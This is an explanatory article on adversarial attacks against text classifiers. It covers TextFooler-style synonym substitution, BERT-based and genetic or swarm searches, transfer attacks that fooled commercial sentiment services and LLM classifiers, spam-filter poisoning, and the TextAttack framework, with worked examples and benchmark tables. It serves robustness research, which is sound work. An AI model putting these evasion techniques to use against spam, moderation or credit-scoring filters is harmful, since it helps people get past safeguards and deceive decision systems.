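# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers: word substitution, spam filters and credit scoring

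## What is an adversarial attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. It can label an email as spam or legitimate, a review as favourable or unfavourable, or a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay. An adversarial attack is a deliberate edit to the text that makes the program pick the wrong class, although a human reader would still classify the text correctly. The edit is often tiny, and swapping one adjective for a synonym can be enough.

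*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea of adversarial attacks back through work on spam filters in 2004. The term "adversarial example" and much of the field's other vocabulary came later, from research on image recognition, and some of it doesn't fit text well.

### How a classifier reaches a verdict

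Most text classifiers learn from examples. People label texts with the correct classes, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a very simple example, in which a logistic regression model classifies a short film review. The model uses six features of the review, including the number of words that appear on a list of positive words (three) and the number that appear on a list of negative words (two). It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, +2.5 for the positive count and −5.0 for the negative count, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z, of 0.833. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this total to a probability between 0 and 1. Here it gives a 70% probability that the review is positive.

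This toy model is easy to attack. If an attacker replaces "great" in the review with a synonym that is not in the list of positive words, the review still expresses the same opinion, but the positive count drops from three to two. The total then falls by 2.5 to −1.667, and the probability falls to 0.16.

Modern classifiers first split text into tokens, the units the model works with. Jurafsky and Martin explain that whole words make poor tokens because the number of distinct words keeps growing as more text is collected, so no vocabulary covers them all. Models therefore use subword tokenization, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into fragments. The course slides *Subword Tokenization* show "skibidi" split into seven single letters. An attacker can exploit this with a typo that turns a frequent word into a rare string. The tokenizer then splits the word into fragments,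 and the model can no longer use much of what it learned about it, while a human reader barely notices the mistake.

Next, the model replaces each token with a word embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words used in similar ways lie close together. GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, gives each word one fixed list, often 300 numbers long. BERT, a widely used language model, learned its representations by predicting hidden words from what Jurafsky and Martin call "the words on both sides". It computes a new list for each occurrence of a word based on its context, so changing one word also changes the numbers for its neighbours. A final layer converts these numbers into one score per class, and the scores add up to 1.

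A spam filter decides whether to block an email by comparing its score with a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine learning course, gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5 the filter blocks both, and with a threshold of 0.95 it blocks only the first. If losing a legitimate email is worse than letting some spam in, the higher threshold may well be the better choice. But it also makes the filter easier to evade, because a spammer has to lower the first email's score by only 0.04 to get under the higher threshold, compared with 0.49 for the lower one.

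A classifier with more than two classes usually picks the one with the highest score, even if that score is below one half. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the second sentence changed the output from "entailment" at 86% to "contradiction" at 43%.

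### The formal definition

Let f be the classifier, x a text and y its correct label, and suppose the classifier gets this text right, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an altered text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y, and C₁(x, x′), C₂(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) all hold.

Each C is a constraint, a yes-or-no test that the altered text must pass to count as valid. The formula follows *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which states the first condition more generally, as a goal the attacker can choose. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the particular wrong class the attacker chose. When there are only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model.

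*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software paper from the same group, gives an example. A BERT-based classifier rated the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler, an attack that substitutes synonyms, changed "perfect" to "spotless", and the classifier then rated the phrase as negative with 100% confidence.

What the constraints are really for is to ensure that y is still the correct label for x′. No program can check this directly. A program that could would be a perfect classifier, and nobody would need f. So attackers rely on stand-ins, which Morris and colleagues sort into four kinds, using Shakespeare's line about comparing thee to a summer's day:

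- Semantics: the meaning must survive. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" fails.
- Grammaticality: the edit must not introduce errors, so "Shall I compares thee" fails.
- Overlap: the two texts must stay similar character by character, which rules out heavy garbling such as "5umm3r's" and worse.
- Non-suspicion: a reader must not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and still gives itself away.

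Which of these matter depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs decent grammar, while someone sharing an illegal PDF can leave obvious traces because the readers know about the evasion. Preserving the meaning also does not always preserve the correct label. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

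### Why text differs from images

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives the usual constraint for images as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, which means that the distance between the original and altered images must not exceed some small number ε. Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. An attacker with access to the model can also compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to shift each pixel.

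Neither part of this carries over to text. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that one cannot compute a gradient with respect to a discrete input in the ordinary way. For example, no word lies one per cent of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". Alzantot and colleagues reject the workaround of making small changes to the word embeddings instead, because it amounts to replacing every word with a near neighbour, which readers may notice.

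Changing a single word can change what a document means, which is a bigger problem for an attack than a visible edit. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a classifier that changes its label is correct. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) likewise says that an adversarial example loses its purpose when the correct output changes along with the model's output. Researchers disagree about how often synonym swaps preserve meaning.

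The attacker then has to search a finite but enormous set of possible edits. If each word in a 20-word review can be left alone or replaced with any of eight others, there are 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion. Attackers don't try them all, and their methods for narrowing the search differ considerably.

### Kinds of attack

The broadest division of attacks is by timing. Evasion attacks, which the formal definition above describes, alter the input to a trained model, while poisoning attacks alter the data the model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on spam filters in which the attackers planted training examples of "spam" filled with words from legitimate mail, causing the trained filter to block legitimate mail more often.

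Evasion attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters, and can compute gradients. HotFlip, for example, uses gradients to choose which characters or words to change. Outsiders rarely have such access to a commercial system, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study these attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

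A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. In a score-based attack, each query returns the model's confidence, so if an edit lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.93, the attacker knows that it helped even though the predicted class has not changed. In a label-only attack, each query returns only the predicted class. Most single edits don't change it, so the attacker gets much less information.

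In a transfer attack, the attacker can prepare without querying the target. The attacker trains or borrows a surrogate model, attacks it with full access, and sends the resulting texts to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. *SEP-Attack* (2026) finds only a few transfer attacks for text, all of which use several surrogates at once.

Authors do not use these labels consistently. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Bangla sentiment classifiers, calls one of its attacks "gray-box" although the attack only queries the model and never uses its gradients or weights. That looks like a score-based black-box attack under the NIST definitions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes black-box attacks in general as building a replica of the model from queries, which fits transfer attacks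 but leaves out most other black-box attacks. It is safer to check what the attacker could see than to trust the label.

The last division is by the unit of text that changes.

Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, or replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. Even very crude edits can work. Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which extra full stops and spaces lowered the scores from Perspective, Google's tool for rating toxic comments. But a spell-checker easily detects many character-level edits.

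Word-level attacks replace, insert or delete whole words, as in the swap of "perfect" for "spotless". Replacements can come from a thesaurus, from words with similar embeddings or from a language model that predicts words to fit the gap. Since each replacement is normally a real word, a spell-checker will not flag it.

Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the text or add a distracting sentence. One recipe that Ahmed and colleagues tested translates a Bangla sentence into English and back, which tends to return the same content in different words. Some attacks, such as TextBugger, mix levels and can misspell a word or replace it with one of similar meaning.

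### Measuring an attack

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test reviews correctly. The attacker skips the other ten because the classifier already gets them wrong, and finds valid adversarial examples for 72 of the 90.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a valid adversarial example, so 72/90, or 80%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack has tried to alter each one. Eighteen reviews survive, which makes 18%. The two are linked:

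accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

Accuracy under attack and the attack's success rate are both useful. If one classifier gets 84 of 100 reviews right and loses half of those to the attack, and another gets 60 right and loses 30% of those, both end up with 42% accuracy under attack. Yet the first is much more accurate on unaltered reviews, while the second is more resistant to the attack.

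Two further measures are the share of words changed and the number of queries the attacker sends to the victim model. The share of words changed is usually an average over the successful examples. Two edits in a 20-word review change 10% of the words, and the single edit in the five-word "perfect performance" phrase changes 20%. To count queries, suppose an attack submits the original review once, then 20 versions with one word missing from each, then eight candidate replacements at each of two positions, which makes 1 + 20 + 16 = 37 queries. The number of queries matters because the operator of a real service can charge for them, limit them or notice a suspicious run of them.

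An attack's success rate means little without the constraints it was measured under. With no constraints, anyone can reach 100% by replacing a positive review with a negative one. Alzantot and colleagues reported a 97% success rate against a film review classifier that was 90% accurate, changing an average of 14.7% of the words. They counted an attack as a failure if it needed to change more than 20% of the words. They note that a higher limit would have raised the success rate but lowered the quality of the altered texts.

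## How does a word substitution attack choose which words to change?

A short review has billions of billions of possible edits, so the attacker has to find the few words that the classifier relies on most and replace them with words a reader would accept. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built TextFooler, which does both using only the classifier's scores. Many later attacks keep its outline and change one part, so it is a good one to learn first.

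### TextFooler step by step

The attacker begins by deleting each word in turn and noting how far the score of the correct class falls. Write F_Y(X) for the score of the correct class Y on the text X, and X∖w for the same text without the word w. The importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

Sometimes deleting a word is enough to change the predicted class. The attacker then adds the rise in the new class's score to the word's importance, which moves the word further up the ranking. With only two classes, this rise equals the fall in the original class's score, so the word's importance doubles.

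The attacker sorts the words by importance, then removes stop words (common function words such as "the" and "when") from the list because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. By this point, the attacker has already used one query on each stop word.

Next comes a list of candidates for the top word. The attacker looks up its nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings and keeps at most 50, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.)

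Ordinary word embeddings would be a poor choice for finding replacement words, because opposites appear in similar contexts and so end up close together. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, and that "west" was the nearest neighbour of "east". They adjusted finished embeddings to reduce the sum of three penalties, which apply when known antonyms are closer than a set distance, when known synonyms are apart, and when words that used to be neighbours have moved away from each other. About 45,000 antonym and synonym pairs came from existing dictionaries, and the adjustment took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

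TextFooler uses these counter-fitted embeddings. The example of "afford" shows why it also needs a filter that allows only replacements with the same part of speech as the original word.

The attacker then puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the sentences before and after. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the attacker keeps the candidate if the cosine similarity of the two lists exceeds a threshold. The pseudocode in Jin and colleagues' paper compares each new version with the text after earlier swaps, so several small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one.

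Finally, the attacker submits every surviving version to the classifier. If any of them flips the label, the attacker picks the one most similar to the original and stops. If none does, the attacker keeps the swap that lowers the correct class's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. This search is greedy, meaning it takes the best step available at each point and never revisits earlier choices.

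### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier rates the review "The service was wonderful and quick" as positive with a score of 0.96. The attacker submits the review once, then six versions, each missing a different word.

| Deleted word | Positive score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| service | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| was | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| wonderful | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| and | 0.95 | 0.01 |
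| quick | 0.81 | 0.15 |

That makes seven queries. Without the stop words, the ranking is "wonderful", "quick", "service".

Suppose "wonderful" has five neighbours in the embeddings. The part-of-speech filter removes "wonderfully". The sentence check, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, removes "prodigious", which scores 0.74. The attacker queries the classifier once for each of the other three. "Splendid" lowers the classifier's score the most, so the attacker keeps it and moves on to "quick". Four candidates for "quick" pass both filters.

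| Version submitted | Similarity to original | Positive score |
|---|---|---|
| marvellous and quick | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| terrific and quick | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| splendid and quick | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| splendid and fast | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| splendid and rapid | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| splendid and swift | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| splendid and speedy | 0.85 | 0.38 |

Both "swift" and "speedy" bring the score below 0.5 and flip the label. "Speedy" lowers the score more, but the attacker picks "swift" because it stays closer to the original. The classifier now rates "The service was splendid and swift" as negative. The attack changed two of the six words and used 1 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 14 queries.

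### What TextFooler did to the classifiers of 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of several datasets. The results below are for BERT, the strongest classifier they tried, and are now out of date.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
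| AG's News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older kinds of network did even worse. A convolutional network that had classified 89.2% of the IMDB reviews correctly got none of them right after the attack, which changed only 3.5% of the words. The fake news detector held up best because TextFooler could easily make a real article look fake to the classifier but was much less able to make a fake one look real.

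The attack is much weaker without the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the MR reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On AG's News, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

Without the sentence check, the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy on MR further, to 6.2%, and needed fewer queries, but its replacements were worse. For example, it changed a review's description of some animated faces from "very expressive" to "very diction".

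### Where the replacements come from

Even with the check in place, a neighbouring word may match the wrong sense of the original, because GloVe and its counter-fitted versions don't account for context. Jin and colleagues report an example in which "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money".

WordNet, a database of synonyms compiled by people, is an obvious alternative. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, used it for an attack called PWWS. The attacker first tries every synonym of every word in the original text, one at a time. For each word i, let ΔPᵢ be the largest fall in the correct class's score that any of its synonyms achieves. Let Sᵢ, the word's saliency, be the fall when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The attacker then makes the swaps in descending order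 of

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = e^(Sᵢ) / Σₖ e^(Sₖ).

So an important word with no effective synonym ranks lower, whereas TextFooler would still try it early. The saliencies of two words in the same text can differ by at most 1, so their weights can differ by at most a factor of e (about 2.7), which a large difference in ΔP can easily outweigh.

In Ren and colleagues' test on IMDB reviews, choosing a good order for replacing words mostly reduced the number of replacements. PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.5% by replacing 3.81% of the words. When they used the same synonyms but went through each review in reading order, accuracy fell to 10%, but the attack replaced 15.06% of the words.

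WordNet also lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS has no step that picks the right sense. In one film review, cruder attacks that drew on the same synonyms turned a "love story" into a "honey taradiddle". PWWS needed only one swap in that review, but it was arguably worse, because it replaced the reviewer's score of "1/10" with "7". The likely cause is a rule for named entities such as people and places, which replaces them with others of the same type that are common in texts of other classes. Ren and colleagues count this as a successful attack, although the new score might well have changed a human reader's judgement of the review too.

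Another problem with WordNet is that it has few or no synonyms for many words. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi et al., 2019) instead uses HowNet, a database that describes the meanings of over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, compared with three or four from WordNet or embeddings.

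The extra substitutes are often words for things of the same kind rather than synonyms. WordNet had no substitutes for "pie", the embeddings gave "pizza" and "shoemaker" (presumably by way of "cobbler"), and HowNet gave "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and dozens more. Swapping one food for another rarely changes whether a review is favourable. But it would invalidate an attack on a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, because a sentence about pie doesn't imply anything about ham.

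Masked language models such as BERT can propose replacements that suit the context, because they learned to predict hidden words. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hide a word and take BERT's top 50 predictions. In their example, a restaurant's service was "poor". An attack that ignores context may replace the word with "broke", while "terrible" would fit. But BERT makes its predictions without seeing the hidden word, so they may not share its meaning. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", BERT may predict "bad".

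BAE filters its candidate words by part of speech and sentence similarity, but some substitutions that change the meaning still get through. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) show BAE changing a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a "short" one and "tears" to "greed". These sentences read smoothly, so the errors are harder to spot than the one in "testify the ransom money", which is ungrammatical.

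*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible instead of masking it. With "cat" left in "I like the cat", BERT's predictions stay closer to that word than they would if it were masked, when "dog" would fit just as well. One pass through BERT also produces candidates for every position. Li and colleagues still had to filter out antonyms for sentiment tasks, since BERT doesn't separate them from synonyms. On IMDB, their attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, slightly below the 13.6% TextFooler left it with, and used 454 queries per review compared with TextFooler's 1,134.

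BAE's results are more mixed. When it only replaced words, it left BERT's accuracy on the MR reviews at 44.05%, a weaker attack than TextFooler, which left it at 30.74% in the same experiment. BAE did better than TextFooler only when it could also insert words; replacing a word and adding another beside it lowered accuracy to 19.21%. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler left accuracy at 11.5% on the same dataset, but the two teams trained their own classifiers and set up the attack separately, so it is risky to compare attacks across papers.

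### Searching for the right combination

A greedy search can miss the best combination of substitutions because it doesn't revisit earlier choices. In the worked example, the attacker chose "splendid" before looking at "quick", and would have kept it even if "terrific" had worked better with a later swap. Population-based searches avoid this by working on many altered versions at once.

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of copies of the text, each with a random word swap. Copies that lower the correct class's score more are more likely to become parents, and each child takes its words from two parents. The attacker then adds more random swaps and repeats the process until a copy changes the classifier's label.

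Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds. Each "particle" is a version of the text, and the attacker records each particle's best version so far and the best overall. In each round, a particle may copy some words from its own best version and then some from the overall best. Early on, it is more likely to copy from its own best, which widens the search, and later from the overall best. The attacker may also swap words at random in any round, but this becomes less likely as more of the particle's words differ from the original, and stops once half of them do.

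Zang and colleagues ran different searches on the same lists of substitutes to separate the effect of the search from that of the vocabulary. They discarded any result that changed more than 25% of the words. Against BERT on a set of short film reviews, with WordNet synonyms, the greedy search succeeded 64.6% of the time, the genetic search 78.4% and the swarm 80.9%. With sememes, the greedy search reached 74.8% and the swarm 91.2%. Both the search and the vocabulary affected the success rate. Compared with the greedy search using WordNet, switching to sememes added about 10 percentage points, and switching to the swarm added about 16.

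Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but they compare two complete attacks, each with its own substitutes and constraints, so they don't show that genetic search is worse. On AG's News, the genetic attack used 3,495 queries per text and left accuracy at 51%, while TextFooler used 357 and left it at 12.5%. The results do show that genetic search can take many queries. Zang and colleagues' swarm has 60 particles and runs for up to 20 rounds, which is up to 1,200 versions of a single text.

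A white-box attacker can estimate the effect of a swap without trying it. Let xᵢ be the embedding of word i, x′ᵢ the embedding of its replacement, and F the score of the correct class. Then

F(x′) − F(x) ≈ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ lists how fast the score changes as each number in the embedding changes. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Ren and colleagues credit the idea to 2016 work by Papernot and others.

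Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with "wonderful" at (0.9, 0.1) and "splendid" at (0.5, 0.3), and that the gradient at "wonderful" is (0.6, −0.2). Replacing "wonderful" with "splendid" changes the embedding by (−0.4, 0.2), so the estimated change in score is −0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.28. That would lower the review's score from 0.96 to 0.68, close to the 0.71 in the table above.

HotFlip applies the same idea to one-hot vectors, which have a position for each possible word or character, with a 1 for the one present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b changes the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, by about ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every possible swap in the text, and the attacker picks the swap that should raise the loss most.

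The formula is reliable only for small steps, and replacing one word with another is often a large step. Ren and colleagues tested an attack that used this estimate to choose WordNet synonyms, and it reduced their convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB to 37.43%. An attack that went through the words in reading order and tried out each synonym reduced it to 10%.

Using gradients to rank words can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Singh and colleagues tested A2T, which ranks words this way, against BERT on the MR reviews. It needed about 18 queries per text, compared with 63 for BAE, but it was less effective, reducing accuracy to 59.76% while BAE reduced it to 36.49%.

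### Attacks published in 2026

TextFooler and BAE are still standard points of comparison. Ahmed and colleagues ran both against Bangla sentiment classifiers that had already been trained on adversarial examples. BAE succeeded 54.2% of the time and TextFooler 32.1%. Newer attacks are designed to use fewer queries or to search more widely.

*SEP-Attack* takes the first route. The attacker prepares everything on four surrogate models and sends the victim at most ten texts. To attack BERT, for example, the surrogates are ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are close relatives of BERT, and two older kinds of network. The attacker combines their outputs into one confidence score for the correct class y,

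δ(X) = Σₙ wₙ [Mₙ(X, y) − max Mₙ(X, y′)],

where Mₙ is the score from surrogate n, wₙ is the weight given to that surrogate, and the maximum is over the wrong classes y′. Nobody knows in advance which surrogate most resembles the victim, so the attacker generates random sets of weights and picks four that differ strongly from one another.

For each set of weights, the attacker ranks the words by deletion and swaps in synonyms, as in TextFooler. But the attacker first changes more than the rules allow, then restores original words until the text is within the limit, starting with those whose return helps the classifier least. This corrects for mistakes in the ranking. Ten rounds for each set of weights produce 40 candidates. The attacker checks how well each one still fools the surrogates after a few more words change, on the theory that a text that fools them only in one exact wording probably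 won't fool the victim. The attacker then sends the victim the ten that hold up best.

An attack counts as successful if any of the ten fools the victim. The attacks on BERT succeeded for 58.8% of AG's News texts, 70.2% of MR reviews, 93.0% of Yelp reviews and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. TextFooler succeeded on only 7.1% of IMDB reviews, but the comparison is unfair because the experiment capped it at 100 queries. TextFooler uses one query per word to build its ranking, and the average IMDB review has 215 words. Jin and colleagues' results without a cap imply a success rate of about 85%. *SEP-Attack* does show that an attacker with very few queries can fool BERT on most texts in these datasets.

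The choice of weights seems to contribute little. On AG's News, the full method gave 58.8%, compared with 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the final selection.

The attack also worked on commercial services. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud's sentiment classifier and 75.3% against Google Cloud's. It also fooled three language models used as classifiers, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% of AG's News texts, though all three are far behind the best models of 2026.

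Nobody checked whether these texts kept their meaning, and some of the published examples seem to change it. "Great pho" became "whopping pho", an "engaging" story became an "implicate" one, and "good" performances became "adequate", which is weaker praise.

Singh and colleagues returned to genetic search with an attack called GAversary. It stores each altered text as a list of positions and replacement words, and starts every member of the population with up to five swaps. To make a new swap, the attacker picks a random word and uses up to four words on either side to find fitting replacements in the counter-fitted embeddings of 2016. The attacker keeps the replacement that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong class.

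Researchers tested GAversary on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, and compared it with two other attacks, BAE and A2T. On the MR reviews, GAversary cut the convolutional network's accuracy from 76.83% to 5.82%, while BAE cut it to 27.58%. GAversary also cut BERT's accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51%. It was much less effective on AG's News, where BERT still classified 73.17% of the texts correctly, down from 95.14%.

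Some of this advantage comes from looser rules. GAversary has no part-of-speech filter and no minimum sentence similarity. Against BERT on MR, it changed 20.74% of the words, compared with BAE's 13.73%, and used about twice as many queries. Singh and colleagues didn't run TextFooler. Its 2019 figures on the same dataset were better for the attacker, with lower classifier accuracy and fewer words changed, although it used somewhat more queries.

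In Singh and colleagues' examples, GAversary often stays closer to the original meaning than BAE, replacing "tears" with "crying" where BAE used "greed". But all three attacks replaced proper nouns, for example changing "Melbourne" to other Australian cities. City names appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are close together, and counter-fitting only pushes apart words that a dictionary lists as opposites. Singh and colleagues suggest detecting names first and leaving them unchanged.

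## How does TextAttack build and compare attacks?

Before 2020, a new attack on text classifiers usually came with its own code, test texts and victim models. If one paper reported a success rate of 90% and another 80%, readers couldn't tell from those figures which attack was better. Rebuilding another paper's attack to compare them fairly took a long time, and papers often left out small details that changed the results. Morris and colleagues wrote TextAttack, a free Python package, so that researchers could run many attacks on the same texts and models.

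Even comparisons within a single paper could be unfair. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point to the 2019 test in which TextFooler beat the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. TextFooler rejected edited texts whose sentence similarity was too low, while the genetic attack rejected words that a language model rated as unlikely in their context. TextFooler's higher success rate could therefore have come from a better search or from a more lenient filter. Another 2019 paper made a worse comparison, reporting that it beat the genetic attack with a method that had no constraint on meaning.

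### The four components

TextAttack builds every attack from four parts:

- The transformation takes a text and returns a list of edited versions, such as one for each synonym of a word.
- The constraints filter out invalid versions.
- The goal function gets the victim model's output for a version, checks whether the attack has succeeded, and scores how close it came.
- The search method decides which words to try and which versions to keep.

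The search method runs the attack as a loop. It calls get_transformations, which, according to TextAttack's *Attack API Reference*, applies the transformation to the current text and then removes every version that fails a constraint. The goal function scores the remaining versions. The search method keeps one or more of them and calls get_transformations again, until a version meets the goal or there is nothing left to try.

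In TextFooler's attack on "The service was wonderful and quick", for example, the search method ranks the words and starts with "wonderful". The transformation returns 50 versions of the sentence, each replacing "wonderful" with one of its nearest words in the embeddings. The constraints remove all but three. The goal function scores those three. The search method then keeps "splendid" and moves on to "quick".

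A recipe is a ready-made set of parts that recreates a published attack. TextAttack launched with 16 of them, including these six:

| Recipe | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity at least 0.5, same part of speech, sentence similarity at least 0.88 | Greedy, words ranked by deletion |
| BAE | 50 predictions from BERT for a hidden word | Same part of speech, sentence similarity at least 0.94 | Greedy, words ranked by deletion |
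| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions from BERT with the word visible | At most 40% of words changed, sentence similarity at least 0.2 | Greedy, words ranked by masking |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | Greedy, words ranked by saliency and best synonym |
| PSO | HowNet substitutes | None | Particle swarm |
| DeepWordBug | Inserted, deleted, swapped or substituted letters | At most 30 single-letter edits | Greedy, words ranked by importance |

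All six also leave stop words alone and never change the same word twice. The sentence similarities are cosines from the Universal Sentence Encoder. (TextFooler's recipe states its threshold as an angle-based score of 0.84, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88.)

BAE and BERT-Attack both get their replacements from BERT and search greedily, but BAE's threshold for sentence similarity is 0.94 and BERT-Attack's is 0.2, which excludes almost nothing. If BERT-Attack succeeds more often, the reason may have little to do with how it finds words.

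Changing one part of an attack creates a new attack. TextFooler usually tries to make a classifier pick the wrong class, but a translation model returns a sentence. To attack a translation model, a researcher only has to replace the goal function, for example with one that succeeds when no word of the original translation is left. The attack still swaps words in the source sentence for near neighbours and checks their part of speech and the sentence's similarity. In a later paper on the software's design, Morris and colleagues changed the transformation instead. They turned PWWS into an attack on a French language model by replacing the English WordNet with a French one, which took a few lines of code.

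### Keeping the text and remembering the answers

Older attack programs often split a text into tokens, threw the original away and edited the tokens. A program could lose capital letters, or treat part of "aren't" as a separate word and replace it, producing "aren'too". If the victim model then made a mistake, the cause might have been the broken text rather than the synonym. TextAttack stores the original text beside its list of words, makes each edit in the original, and gives the victim model an ordinary string to tokenize in its own way.

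Caching also affects results. A search often returns to a text it has already tried, especially a genetic search, which keeps recombining the same few edits. TextAttack saves the model's output for each text and whether the text passed the constraints, then reuses both when the text comes up again. This alone made the genetic attack about five times faster.

Morris and colleagues measured how many queries caching saved when attacking a BERT classifier on 100 short film reviews. The genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per review, of which 736 were repeats that could be answered from the cache, leaving about 293 to send to the classifier. The particle swarm attack made 3,745, of which 3,080 were repeats, leaving about 665. Counting repeats can therefore more than triple the number of queries reported for the same attack, which matters if the victim is a service that charges for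 each query.

### What happens when only the search changes

Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to test how much the search method contributes to an attack. They fixed three search spaces, each combining one transformation with a set of constraints. The replacement words came from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet. All three spaces required the same part of speech and a similarity of at least 0.9, though they didn't all use the same similarity measure. The researchers then ran each search method in each space.

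TextAttack includes two search methods that don't rank words in advance. Plain greedy search tries every replacement for every word, keeps the best version, and repeats. Beam search keeps several of the best versions at each step, so an early mistake is less likely to make the attack fail. Both need many queries on long texts. In a 100-word review with eight substitutes per word, the first step of plain greedy search takes 800 queries. An attack that ranks words by deleting each one in turn needs 100 queries for the ranking and then only eight for the first word.

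These are the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

| Search method | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, keeping 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
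| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

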